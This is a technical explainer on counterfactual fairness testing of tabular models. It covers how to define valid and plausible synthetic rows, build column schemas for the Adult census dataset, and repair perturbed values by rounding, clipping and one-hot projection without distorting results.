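# Keeping synthetic counterfactual inputs valid when testing tabular models for fairness

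## What a counterfactual test input is and when it is valid

Counterfactual fairness testing checks whether a model treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision. A tester takes one person's record, changes the protected attribute, runs the model on both versions and compares the decisions. The method suits tabular models, whose input is one row of a table with a fixed set of numeric and categorical columns. Lenders, employers and benefit offices keep their records in this form.

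### One row and its copy

Many researchers try out their methods on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a table of 48,842 people that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. It has 14 columns, and the task is to predict from them whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24 percent do, according to the dataset's original codebook, which survives in a copy, Grinnell College's *uci census codebook*. Here is one row, from the version that Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, hosts:

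| Column | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| age | whole number | 52 |
| workclass | type of employment, 8 categories | Self-emp-not-inc |
| fnlwgt | survey weight, for scaling the sample to the population | 209,642 |
| education | level of education, 16 categories | HS-grad |
| education-num | the same level as a number, 1 to 16 | 9 |
| marital-status | 7 categories | Married-civ-spouse |
| occupation | 14 categories | Exec-managerial |
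| relationship | position in the family, 6 categories | Husband |
| race | 5 categories | White |
| sex | 2 categories | Male |
| capital-gain | number | 0 |
| capital-loss | number | 0 |
| hours-per-week | whole number | 45 |
| native-country | 41 categories | United-States |

This man earned more than $50,000. Suppose a model predicts this correctly. The tester changes sex to Female, keeps the other thirteen values the same and runs the model again. If the model then predicts $50,000 or less, the change of sex caused the different prediction, because nothing else changed.

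Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, give the usual formal version. Let f be the model, and let x and x′ be two rows. The conditions are:

- x_p ≠ x′_p for at least one protected column p;
- x_q = x′_q for every unprotected column q;
- f(x) ≠ f(x′).

Two rows that meet the conditions on the columns are a counterfactual pair. If the model's outputs for them also differ, they are a discriminatory pair, and researchers call either row an individual discriminatory instance, or IDI. Ma and colleagues give an example of two encoded census rows that differ only in sex, where the model returned class 0 for the man and class 1 for the woman. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which of the two received the better outcome.

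Sex has two values in Adult, so one altered copy of each row is enough, but attributes with more values need more copies. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) tries every combination of protected values until one changes the decision. This takes up to nine copies of each row for sex and race together, and up to 739 when age from 17 to 90 is added. For models that return a score instead of a yes or no, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) counts a pair as discriminatory when the two scores differ by more than a user-set threshold.

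Paired inputs can reveal discrimination that a simpler comparison of approval rates between groups would miss. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a lender that approves a random 30 percent of one racial group and the 30 percent of another with the most savings. The approval rates match, yet two applicants with identical finances can get different decisions because of race. Galhotra and colleagues also point out that the tester doesn't need to know the right decision for anyone, only whether the two outputs agree. But a test that compares only outputs does not detect impossible inputs, so a pair of nonsensical rows counts as much as a pair of rows describing real people.

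The copy in the example is already questionable in this respect because its relationship column still says Husband. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes Husband to Wife along with the sex, and allows such adjustments wherever another column depends on the protected one. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, uses the term "causal fairness" when only the protected attribute changes and "counterfactual fairness" when the columns causally linked to it change too. In both cases, the original row and its copy form a counterfactual pair.

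### Why testers make up rows

A tester can sensibly start by flipping the sex in each of the 48,842 real rows of Adult, but the model will also be used on people who are not in the table. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses an 11-column version of Adult with 45,222 complete rows and puts the number of possible rows at 4.81 billion, so the data cover about one possible input in 106,000. This share varies widely between datasets. It is one in 444 for the paper's law school data and about one in 14.5 billion for its KDD dataset, which has 19 columns.

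The tester would gain even less by looking for ready-made pairs among the real people. The codebook lists only six duplicate or conflicting rows in the whole Adult dataset, so two people who match on everything except sex must be rare. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a model can discriminate even if its training data contain no pair that would show it.

These ratios somewhat overstate the case, because the number of possible rows is found by multiplying the number of values in each column, and many of those combinations describe no real person. The combinations the tester excludes determine how much of the unexplored space is worth exploring.

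Running the model on billions of rows is impractical, so Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, draws inputs uniformly at random from a schema of permitted values. It estimates the causal discrimination score, which is the share of inputs for which changing the protected attribute changes the output. After r samples with an observed share p, the margin of error is z·√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). Themis stops once the margin falls below a bound chosen by the user. If the true share is 13 percent, estimating it to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes roughly 4,300 samples. This takes little compute, and the formula does not depend on the number of columns. But the score is a share of all the rows the schema permits, so if most of those rows describe impossible people, the score mostly reflects the model's outputs for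 people who could not exist.

### Search and flip

A test of this kind involves two sorts of change. The search perturbs unprotected columns in existing rows to produce new rows to test. The flip changes the protected column in a row, which turns the row into a pair and is the only change that can reveal discrimination.

Du and Chen give a small example with five columns, the first of which is protected. A search step changes the pair (0, 7, 4, 5, 1) and (1, 7, 4, 5, 1) to (0, 2, 8, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 8, 5, 3). Three unprotected values change in the same way in both rows, so the rows still form a counterfactual pair.

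Either change can make a row invalid, usually in different ways. Aequitas, Udeshi and colleagues' tool, searches near a known discriminatory row by picking one unprotected column and adding or subtracting 1. For the 52-year-old above, changing the weekly hours from 45 to 46 causes no problem. Changing education-num from 9 to 10 makes the row contradict itself, because 10 is the code for Some-college and the education column still contains HS-grad. Flipping the sex then adds the separate Husband problem, and fixing one leaves the other in place.

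Most of the research effort since 2017 has gone into the search for discriminatory rows. Themis sampled at random within each column's permitted values. Aequitas, which Udeshi and colleagues published in 2018, samples at random until it finds a discriminatory row and then explores similar rows, on the hypothesis that models respond smoothly to small changes and so discriminatory rows sit close together. Up to 70 percent of the inputs it generated were discriminatory. Agarwal and colleagues published symbolic generation the same year. Their method approximates the model around a row with a small decision tree, negates one of the tree's conditions and uses a constraint solver to produce a row that fits the new set of conditions. Gradient methods came next. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes ADF, which uses the gradient, a measure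 of how strongly each input value affects the model's output, to move rows towards the decision boundary. ADF then samples around each discriminatory row it finds. Its successor, EIDIG, needs fewer gradient computations, and *MAFT* (2024) reports matching EIDIG's results with gradients estimated without access to the model's internals. *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists ten generators in this line of work.

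For years, researchers compared generators mainly by how many discriminatory rows they found and how fast. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, objected that many of these rows were unlike any real person, and built a generator that searches inside a model of the data distribution. They still made each pair by changing only the protected attribute. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, find the same practice throughout the fairness testing literature they review, including the papers that set out to produce natural rows.

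### Column limits, linked columns and plausibility

Du and Chen call a rule about a single column an atomic constraint. It specifies the column's type, range or list of categories. In the Adult dataset, they allow ages from 17 to 90, so a search step that changes an age from 90 to 91 breaks the rule. Clipping would correct this by replacing 91 with the nearest bound, 90.

A cross-feature constraint is a rule that two or more columns must satisfy together. The clearest example in Adult is the match between education and education-num. In the first hundred rows on Hugging Face, every HS-grad has a 9 and every Bachelors has a 13. A row that pairs HS-grad with 10 breaks this rule, but checking each column separately would miss the error because both values are permitted. A row is a valid input when it satisfies all the atomic and cross-feature constraints in force.

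The standard definitions of a discriminatory pair guarantee only that each value is permitted in its own column, not that the values are consistent with each other. Ma and colleagues, like Udeshi and colleagues before them, define the input domain as a product, 𝕀 = 𝕀₁ × 𝕀₂ × … × 𝕀ₙ, where 𝕀ₖ is the set of values that column k may take. This product contains every combination of permitted values, so it can express only atomic constraints. For example, the two education columns have 16 values each, which makes 256 combinations, but only 16 are valid if each level has exactly one code. Relationship and sex make 12 combinations, of which ten are valid if Husband goes with Male and Wife with Female. A generator that fills every column independently and uniformly would satisfy both rules about 5 percent of the time, and these are only two of the rules the data obey.

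*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which both rows of a pair must belong to a set D of inputs that meet the domain constraints. An impossible copy is therefore not evidence of fairness or unfairness. This definition is better for an auditor, but it excludes only the inputs that break the rules written into D.

A plausible input is a valid row that also resembles rows found in the real population. A valid row can be implausible, such as one describing a person aged 90 who works 99 hours a week. Both values occur in the Adult dataset and no rule forbids the combination, but the only two people over 65 in the first hundred rows worked 20 hours and 2. Xiao and colleagues call plausibility naturalness and measure it by how closely the value distributions and correlations in a generated set match those in the original data.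 Validity is a yes or no for each row, whereas plausibility is a matter of degree, and measures like these describe a whole set of rows more than any single one.

Papers do not always make this distinction in the same way. Xiao and colleagues' example of an unnatural input is a loan to a 10-year-old. In Adult, that age would already break an atomic constraint, because Becker kept only people over 16. The literature on adversarial attacks, which alter an input to mislead a model, also separates column limits from linked columns, but under other names. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 38 of 53 studies enforce "structural constraints" such as types and ranges, and 28 address "inter-feature relationships".

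The word "valid" has more than one meaning in the literature. In work on counterfactual explanations, a counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's prediction. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) and *CEL* (2026) both use the word this way and score plausibility separately, so a row for a person who could not exist can still count as valid. An explanation method looks for a small change to someone's record that would change the decision, such as the extra income that would get a refused loan approved. A fairness tester chooses the change beforehand, by giving the protected attribute a new value, and hopes that the decision stays the same. Dahal and Kacker use "valid counterfactual" in another sense, to mean a natural row that lies closer to the original than the rows from competing methods do.

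However, Galhotra and colleagues warn that restricting a test to real-world inputs may hide discrimination that a wider test would reveal, and they call the result of a restricted test "apparent discrimination". This is a good reason to be wary of plausibility filters, which may remove rare applicants whom the model treats badly. It is a much weaker reason to keep a row whose two education columns disagree, because no applicant has that record, and enough such rows can make a model look more or less fair than it is.

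Rules that involve the protected attribute are harder to decide on. Du and Chen assume there are none, because such a rule can itself be unfair. For example, a minimum age for a university degree would exclude a very talented student who graduated early. Their reasoning seems right for age and degrees, but having no such rules at all also means accepting the 52-year-old woman whom the table lists as a husband, even though the survey has a separate category for wives.

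## Deciding which values each column may take

Before a tester changes any row, someone has to write down which values each column may take. This record, the column schema, has one entry per column, stating the atomic constraints that the rest of the test enforces. Generators draw new values from the schema, clipping uses its bounds, and the final check compares every row with it, so a wrong entry affects the whole test.

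### What the schema records

Each entry gives:

- the type: numeric, ordinal (categories in an order, such as school grades), nominal (categories in no order, such as countries) or binned (a number stored as ranges);
- the unit, including exactly what the number counts;
- the lower and upper bound;
- the step size, which is 1 for whole numbers;
- the allowed categories, spelled as the model expects them;
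- the codes for missing values;
- whether the test may change the column, and in which direction.

Limits on the direction in which a value may change matter most for counterfactual explanations, which should suggest only changes that a person could make. Nobody can become younger, so an explanation may only increase age. A fairness search can change age in either direction because it makes up a different applicant.

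The schema also has to describe the data at one stage of processing. For example, a 94-year-old may type 94 into a form, but the lender's software converts every age above 90 to 90 before running the model. An age of 94 is then valid on the form but not in the model's input. For a fairness test, the schema should normally describe the model's input, because the tester inserts the synthetic rows there.

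Published documentation rarely gives a complete schema. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists every category for Adult but describes age, weekly hours and the other numeric columns only as "continuous", with no bounds. *Adult data set*, a page from the SCI2S research group at the University of Granada, has a machine-readable header that does give bounds. It defines age as a real number from 17.0 to 90.0, but these are the smallest and largest ages in the data, and the type would allow an age of 42.7.

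Profiling software, which summarises each column automatically, can produce a first draft. YData's *Dataset statistics* (2024) profiles the 32,561 rows of Adult's training file. It took six seconds to generate and gives ranges, percentiles and counts for every column. But it classes education-num as a real number, and its column definitions are placeholders such as "definition 0", which a person still has to replace.

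### Where numeric limits come from

The smallest and largest observed values are the quickest limits to find, but they depend on how many rows the tester has. The largest survey weight in Adult's training file is 1,484,705, while *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey with a detailed datasheet on Adult, gives 1,490,400 for the full dataset. Limits from the training file would reject at least one real person in the test file. Allowing only observed values would be stricter still. The training file has people aged 88 and 90 but none aged 89, and its weekly hours include only 94 of the whole numbers from 1 to 99.

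A few extreme values can also greatly widen a column's range. In the training file, 159 people have a capital gain of 99,999, and the next highest value is 41,310. The 99,999 is a top code, a cap that the Census Bureau put on large amounts to protect people's identities. A generator that draws uniformly from the whole range would put about 59 percent of its rows in the empty gap between those two values.

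Using quantiles to remove outliers cuts off a fixed share of rows at each end, and those rows represent real people. The 5th and 95th percentiles of age in the training file are 19 and 63. Limits set there exclude 945 people aged 17 or 18. They also exclude everyone aged 70 or over, about 1,000 people in the full dataset, which would be a serious loss in a test for age discrimination. For capital losses, both percentiles are 0 because 95 percent of people reported none, so quantile limits would fix that column at zero and exclude the 1,519 people in the training file who had a loss.

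A survey's codebook explains how the staff recorded answers, including extreme values and values that nobody in the sample had. IPUMS, a project that distributes US survey data, notes that an age of 90 in the 1994 files means 90 or older, which is why Adult's training file has 43 people aged 90 and only three aged 88. From February 2002 the survey recorded everyone over 80 as 80, and since April 2004 it has used 80 for ages 80 to 84 and 85 for anyone older. An age of 82 is valid in Adult but cannot occur in the newer files, so a schema has to match the year of the data.

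Codebooks can also correct a tester's assumptions about a column's range. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced newer datasets built from the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey. The survey's codes for personal income run from −19,998, which stands for a loss of that size or more, to 4,209,995. A tester who assumed incomes start at 0 would reject records of people who lost money that year.

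A codebook describes the whole survey, but the model's table may hold only part of it, so the tester also needs to know how the rows were filtered. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (1995), which documents the 1994 data, has employment information on people aged 15 and over. The Adult dataset starts at 17 because of Becker's filter, which also required at least one hour of work a week and an income above $100.

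Law and business policy set limits that the data may not show. A lender might accept only applicants aged 18 or over, for example, but an auditor couldn't learn that rule from the Adult dataset, whose training file includes 395 people aged 17. Auditors should also be somewhat wary of policy limits. If a bank refuses mortgages to anyone over 70 and the auditor copies that limit into the schema, the test can no longer detect how the bank treats older applicants.

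The remaining source is the range that the deployed system accepts. This range is often too wide, since a form that accepts any three-digit age will accept 150, but it seems the best outer limit for an audit of a working system because the system would never make a decision on a row outside it. The codebook can then rule out values that describe nobody, and policy can narrow the range further unless the audit is testing that policy. The observed range is better for checking the schema than for setting limits. When a real row breaks the schema, either the row or the schema is wrong, and the tester should find out which. Quantiles can help to judge plausibility, but they are a poor test of validity.

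### Categories that look like numbers

Many models need numbers as input, so testers often replace each category with an integer. Nominal, ordinal and binned columns then all look numeric, and a search that adds or subtracts 1 will treat them alike. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the first three relationship values as Wife, Own-child and Husband. If these are coded as 0, 1 and 2, Own-child becomes the midpoint between Wife and Husband. Similarly, adding 1 to the code for the first country on the list changes the value from United States to Cambodia. Each new value is permitted, but the size of the step means nothing. The schema should therefore define no step for a nominal column, and the search should be able to pick any allowed category.

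Education is harder to classify. Delve's *The Adult dataset*, documentation from a University of Toronto benchmark collection, offers two versions of the prediction task, one treating education as nominal and the other as ordinal. Ordinal seems right for most of the scale, since a master's degree comes after a bachelor's. But Adult codes vocational associate degrees as 11 and academic ones as 12, and it is hard to call either one higher. The American Community Survey similarly codes a regular high school diploma as 16 and an equivalent credential as 17. The steps between Adult's codes are also uneven. Going from 2 to 3 moves a person from grades 1–4 to grades 5–6, while going from 13 to 14 adds a master's degree.

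Binned columns can be more misleading because they began as real numbers. One coding of weekly hours in the World Bank's data catalogue runs as follows:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 to 14 hours |
| 2 | 15 to 29 hours |
| 3 | 30 to 39 hours |
| 4 | 40 to 48 hours |
| 5 | 49 hours or more |
| 8 | unknown |
| 9 | not in universe |

"Not in universe" means that the question did not apply to the person. If a tester reads this column as a number from 0 to 9, the search can produce the undefined codes 6 and 7, and will treat 9 as the longest working week. A step of 1 between real bins also varies in size. Another column in the World Bank's catalogue records weeks worked in a year, with code 1 for 1 to 13 weeks and code 5 for 48 or 49. Moving from code 1 to code 2 can add from 1 to 25 weeks.

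### Missing, merged and rare categories

Missing-value codes also cause trouble in ordinary numeric columns, and they can differ between versions of the same question. In IPUMS data, *UHRSWORKLY*, which records usual weekly hours in the previous year, uses 999 when the question did not apply. *UHRSWORK1*, which records hours in the main job, does the same and adds 997 for hours that vary. Testers can easily spot these codes because a week has only 168 hours, but a code of 0 is harder to notice. In *UH_HRSLYR_A1*, another version of last year's hours, 0 means that the question did not apply. In the 1994–1998 annual files for *UHRSWORKT*, which records total hours at all jobs, 0 can mean that the hours vary, that the person has none, or that the question did not apply.

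Some missing-value codes carry information about the person. The American Community Survey has a column for whether someone gave birth in the past year, and its "not applicable" code covers all men, plus women under 15 or over 50. Because the code depends on sex and age, a tester who changes either may have to change the code too.

In Adult, about 7 percent of rows have a missing value, always in workclass, occupation or native-country. Some of the missing countries were evidently recorded in the original survey. Ding and colleagues could match every row of Adult to that survey only by changing the country codes for Russia and Guyana to "unknown", and they don't know why. Adult has no category for either country. SCI2S distributes the common version of the dataset without the incomplete rows, so it also leaves out the people from Russia and Guyana.

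A deployed model will receive categories that its training data lacked. Adult's country list has Yugoslavia but not Serbia or Croatia. It names no African country, unless the unexplained entry "South" stands for South Africa. The auditor has to find out what the deployed system does with a Nigerian applicant. If it rejects the form, Nigeria doesn't belong in the schema. If it converts the country to "unknown" or "other", that is the value to test, and many unrelated countries will share it.

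Merged categories and "other" have the same drawback. Adult combines Guam, the US Virgin Islands and other territories into one category, and it has an Other category for race. Changing a person's race from White to Other produces a permitted value, but no one can say which group the new row represents. The change is still worth testing because real applicants have this value, but the auditor should report the result separately and not as evidence about any particular group.

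The schema should normally keep rare categories. One country appears in only one row of the training file, and a list learned from that file would have left the country out if the row had landed in the other file. But a category can appear in the data and still not make sense. Seven people in the training file have the employment type Never-worked, although Becker's filter admitted only people who worked at least an hour a week. The two columns may refer to different periods, but a tester should still look into such rows before generating more of them.

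### Shared or separate limits

A single set of limits for everyone mostly reflects the largest groups. The training file has 271 people in the race category Other, 0.8 percent of the rows. All of them could have values above the 95th percentile of some column, and a limit set there would exclude the entire group.

The same limit can also exclude very different shares of each group. Ding and colleagues calculate that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States in 1994, but the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. An upper limit at that income would exclude 24 percent of the population but only 11 percent of women. That limit is too low for any sensible test, but higher limits are likely to be uneven in the same way, and a minimum income would probably exclude the largest share of people in the groups that earn least.

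Learning separate limits for each group tends to make small groups look more restricted than they are. A group of 271 people will usually have a lower maximum age than the training file's 27,816 White people, even if both groups live equally long. Changing someone's race could then make their age invalid for no good reason.

Setting separate limits for each group can also build past exclusion into the test. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool that infers column limits from data and lets users override them. In the paper's example, the data give women's salaries a range of 2,000 to 30,000, and the user changes it to 5,000 to 50,000. Under the original range, a woman earning 40,000 would be an invalid input, so the test would never compare her with a man on the same salary. If women's salaries were low in the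 data because employers had kept women out of better-paid jobs, the original range would turn that exclusion into a rule about which salaries are valid for women.

It is safer to use one range for everyone, wide enough to include the real values of every group. A separate limit for one group needs a justification other than the observed data, as with the survey column on giving birth.

### A schema for five Adult columns

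The entries below apply these choices to a test of sex or race discrimination.

| | age | hours-per-week | education | relationship | native-country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | numeric | numeric | ordinal | nominal | nominal |
| Unit | years at last birthday | usual hours a week | highest level reached | role in the household | country or territory |
| Lower bound | 17 | 1 | Preschool (1) | none | none |
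| Upper bound | 90, meaning 90 or older | 99, meaning 99 or more | Doctorate (16) | none | none |
| Step | 1 | 1 | one level | none | none |
| Categories | none | none | 16 | 6 | 41 |
| Missing code | none | none | none | none | ? |
| May the search change it? | yes, up or down | yes, up or down | yes, up or down, with education-num | only with the columns linked to it | yes, between named countries |

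For age, Becker's filter sets the lower bound and the survey's top code sets the upper bound. Age 89 is allowed even though it is absent from the training file, because the coding does not exclude it. If the audit is about age discrimination, only the flip may change this column, not the search.

For weekly hours, the lower bound again comes from the filter, which also removed any code of 0. Adult's documentation does not explain the value 99, but IPUMS defines it as "99 hours or more" in the version of the question that seems to match. The counts in the training file support this, with 85 people at 99 hours, 11 at 98 and two at 97. Almost half of the people work exactly 40 hours, so a step of 1 will often produce a less common but still valid value such as 41.

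The order of the education levels has to come from education-num, because the official category list starts with Bachelors and ends with Preschool. Preschool stays in the schema although only 51 people in the training file have it. Every change to education must also change education-num.

The search should not change the relationship column by itself, since Husband and Wife depend on sex and marital status. This is partly because Adult codes husbands and wives separately. The American Community Survey uses a single "husband/wife" category, which a change of sex would not contradict. That survey also has a category for unmarried partners, which Adult lacks, so an auditor of a model trained on Adult would need to know how the deployed system converts that category into one of Adult's.

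The schema keeps the original spellings of native countries, including "Columbia" and "Holand-Netherlands", because the model would treat a corrected spelling as a new category. The original file marks an unknown country with a question mark. Rows with that mark can stay in the test, but the search should not replace a known country with it, because that would change how much the lender knows about the applicant and make the result hard to interpret. The search should also avoid changing anyone's country to "South" until someone establishes which country it means. If the audit treats national origin as protected, only the flip may change this column, and the tester has to choose which of the 40 other categories to compare with each person's own.

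## Keeping perturbed values inside each column's limits

Once the schema exists, the tester must make sure every synthetic row satisfies it. For rules about a single column, a program can repair a row with a couple of comparisons per column, without revisiting any column. Most problems come from numbers that stand for categories or missing values, because such a number can be within its range and still represent the wrong category or wrongly mark a value as missing.

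### Repairing one column at a time

Suppose a search has produced a person aged 93 who works 0 hours a week, while the schema allows ages from 17 to 90 and hours from 1 to 99. The schema permits every allowed age with every allowed number of hours, so the tester can find the nearest allowed row by choosing each value separately, without comparing all 7,326 combinations. The nearest age is 90 and the nearest number of hours is 1, so the nearest row is (90, 1).

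This works for any number of columns because the allowed rows form a product of per-column sets. Let x be the perturbed row and z an allowed row. The squared distance between them has one term per column:

d(x, z)² = w₁(x₁ − z₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − zₙ)²

The positive weights w set how much each column counts. Each term contains only one of z's values, and choosing that value never restricts the others, so the tester can minimise each term separately. For a column with a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the answer is:

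zᵢ = min(max(xᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ)

This is the formula for clipping, and the time it takes is proportional to the number of columns.

The result does not depend on the weights, so the tester does not have to decide how many hours of work should count as much as one year of age. Rules that link columns make this choice necessary, because repairing one value can then force a change in another.

### Units, rounding and order

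A full repair has four steps:

1. Convert each number back to its original units.
2. Round it to the column's step size.
3. Clip it to the column's range.
4. Choose one category for each one-hot group.

The tester then encodes the row again and runs the model on it.

Because many models take scaled numbers, the tester converts each value back to its original units before rounding. If 17 becomes 0 and 90 becomes 1, the 52-year-old from the Adult example has a scaled age of 0.479. A search that adds 0.05 moves this to 0.529, or 55.65 years. The tester rounds this to 56, then scales it back to 0.534. Rounding the scaled value directly would give 0 or 1, turning every age into 17 or 90.

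Rounding and clipping give the same result in either order as long as both bounds are values the column can take. Suppose a lender accepts loan amounts in steps of 500, but the schema has an upper bound of 9,900. Clipping first leaves an amount of 9,880 unchanged, and rounding then raises it to 10,000, above the bound. Rounding first and then clipping gives 9,900, which the lender doesn't accept. If the bound is changed to 9,500, both orders give 9,500.

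*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for adversarial attacks on tabular models that uses a similar order. In each round, its algorithm, TabPGD, moves the values, rounds the whole numbers, picks a category for each one-hot group and clips to the column's range. A last clip limits each number's total change to a thirtieth of the column's range. For age in Adult that is 2.43 years, so the 52-year-old's age must stay between 49.57 and 54.43. Because this clip comes after the rounding, the algorithm as printed could turn a rounded age of 55 into 54.43. A tester who sets this kind of limit should narrow it to whole years, here 50 to 54.

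Rounding can also stop a search from moving. If a search starts at an age of 52, adds 0.3 years at a time and rounds after every step, the age stays at 52. The search can avoid this by keeping an unrounded running value and rounding only the copy that goes to the model.

The model has to run again after the repair, because the repair may undo what the search found. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how often this happens with AURORA, their tool for testing models against attacks. They used 1,000 records of network traffic and tried to make a model classify the harmful ones as harmless. Two attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, succeeded every time when they could use any values. When AURORA repaired the rows after the attacks had finished, the success rates fell to 48 percent for HopSkipJump and 12 percent for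 Boundary Attack. A fairness tester who counts discriminatory pairs before repairing their rows could overcount in the same way.

### Categories after one-hot encoding

One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one column per category, and exactly one of these holds a 1 in each row. In the Adult dataset, the eight categorical columns become 99, so each row grows from 14 columns to 105.

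One-hot encoding turns a column with three categories into three entries, exactly one of which must be 1 and the others 0. A search that treats the entries as ordinary numbers might produce (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). These values pass a range check because each is between 0 and 1, but they don't encode a category. Requiring each entry to be 0 or 1 isn't enough, since only three of the eight possible settings are valid. For Adult's native-country column, 41 of about 2.2 trillion settings are valid. The entries have to be checked together, so an atomic constraint on the original column becomes a cross-feature constraint on the encoded columns.

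This linked rule applies only within a group, so the tester can treat each group as a single unit with its own allowed set, and the product argument works again. If v is the group's current values and eₖ is the valid setting with a 1 in position k, the squared distance between them is |v|² − 2vₖ + 1, which is smallest where vₖ is largest. The nearest valid setting therefore puts the 1 at the largest entry. For example, (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) becomes (1, 0, 0).

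Silva and colleagues list three faults that a check should look for: an entry other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, and no 1 at all. A group with no 1 can be valid, because some encoders leave out one category and represent it with all zeros, so the tester has to know how the model's encoder works. AURORA counts every all-zero group as invalid because it can't distinguish an omitted category from an error.

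Without the repair, HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in the AURORA experiment, in a group of columns that should hold only zeros and a single 1. The model still returned predictions because it was built from decision trees, which only compare each value with a threshold. A huge number therefore has the same effect as a 1, and a record can count as several categories at once. When the attack had no target class, 81.8 percent of predictions changed without the repair and 42.9 percent with it.

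Choosing the largest entry can also leave a search stuck on one category. If a small step changes (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0), the repair changes it back. TabPGD avoids this by summing each category's gradients over all rounds so far and choosing the category with the largest total, so many small gradients favoring the same category can eventually change the choice.

Encoding also affects how large a change appears to be. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, warns that one-hot encoding strongly affects sparsity, or how few columns an attack changes. Switching someone from one category to another changes two encoded entries by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Dahal and Kacker report this distance for flipping race in Adult. If age is scaled from 0 to 1, going from 17 to 90 is a distance of only 1. To limit how far a row may move, a tester should therefore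 count changed categories in the original columns and set separate limits for numeric columns.

### How clipping can invent a country

Integer codes avoid the problem of half-categories, but clipping them can be worse than leaving them alone. The 2021 paper on ADF, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, contains a clear example. ADF clips each column after every perturbation in order "to filter out unreal perturbed inputs". The example starts from this row of Adult, which has 13 columns because education-num is missing:

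[4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100]

The gradient gives a direction for each column, where 1 means up, −1 means down and 0 means no change:

[0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1]

After adding the two and clipping, ADF has this row:

[4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39]

Seven columns had a direction other than 0:

| Column | Original | Direction | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
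| workclass | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| marital-status | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| occupation | 1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| relationship | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| sex | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| hours-per-week | 40 | +1 | 41 | 41 |
| native-country | 100 | −1 | 99 | 39 |

Clipping does no harm to marital status, since it only returns the code to its original value. The change to native country is much more serious. The data use codes 0 to 39 for the 40 countries and 100 for a missing value. Subtracting 1 from 100 gives 99, which isn't a valid code, and clipping changes it to 39, the last country on the list. The new record therefore assigns an arbitrary country to a person whose country was unknown.

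ADF clips the whole row, so it would assign a country to any row that lacks one, even if the search left that column alone. ADF found that the clipped row was discriminatory and started its next search from it. That search changed the weekly hours from 41 back to 40 and counted the result as another discriminatory row, still with the invented country, 39. The model may well discriminate against people from that country, but the example cannot show whether it would have treated the original person, whose country was unknown, in the same way.

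ADF's algorithm is supposed to skip protected attributes, but the printed direction raises sex by 1. For the man, coded 1, this gives 2, which clipping returns to 1, hiding the error. The other row in the pair describes a woman, coded 0, and the same step would have changed her code to 1, making the two rows identical. The rows still differ in sex in the paper's next example, so this may be only a printing error, but it is a good reason to check for unexpected changes before clipping as well as after.

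A range check on category codes does not preserve their meaning. The allowed codes for country are 0 to 39 and 100, but the clipping formula assumes a range without gaps. Replacing an unlisted code with the nearest allowed one makes no sense for a nominal column. It would turn 60 into 39 and 80 into 100, although it happens to be right here when it turns 99 back into 100. The program should instead reject an unlisted code and pick again from the list.

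Missing values in numeric columns need similar treatment. *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features* (Mueller, Gruber and Fok, 2026) describes TabCascade, a generator that first determines whether a numeric value is missing, equal to a very common number such as 0, or an ordinary number. It generates an exact figure only for ordinary numbers. A tester can follow the same rule without training a generator by storing "missing" separately from the number and changing only the number during the search.

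### Pile-up at the bounds

Clipping a numeric column makes each value valid but can distort the column's distribution. Suppose a tester perturbs the age of a 20-year-old by adding an amount drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. Of the results, 35 percent are below 17, and clipping moves them all to 17. In Adult's training file, only 1.2 percent of people are 17.

The alternatives are to redraw the value until it falls within the range, to reject the whole row, or to mask the forbidden values so that the generator can't choose them. For the 20-year-old, they compare as follows before rounding:

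| Method | Share at exactly 17 | Average new age | Average draws per usable row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 35% | 21.2 | 1 |
| Redrawing | almost none | 23.5 | 1.54 |
| Rejecting | almost none | 23.5 | 1.54 |
| Masking | almost none | 23.5 | 1 |

Clipping has the advantage of staying closer to the original average. But if it piles up rows at age 17 and the model treats 17-year-olds unusually, the results will give that treatment far too much weight. Clipping also wastes tests, because many of the rows will be duplicates.

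Rejecting rows discards many of them when several columns can go out of range. If six columns each had an independent 35 percent chance of doing so, only about 7.5 percent of rows would be kept. Redrawing each column separately avoids this loss. Like clipping, it can be done one column at a time because each column has its own limits.

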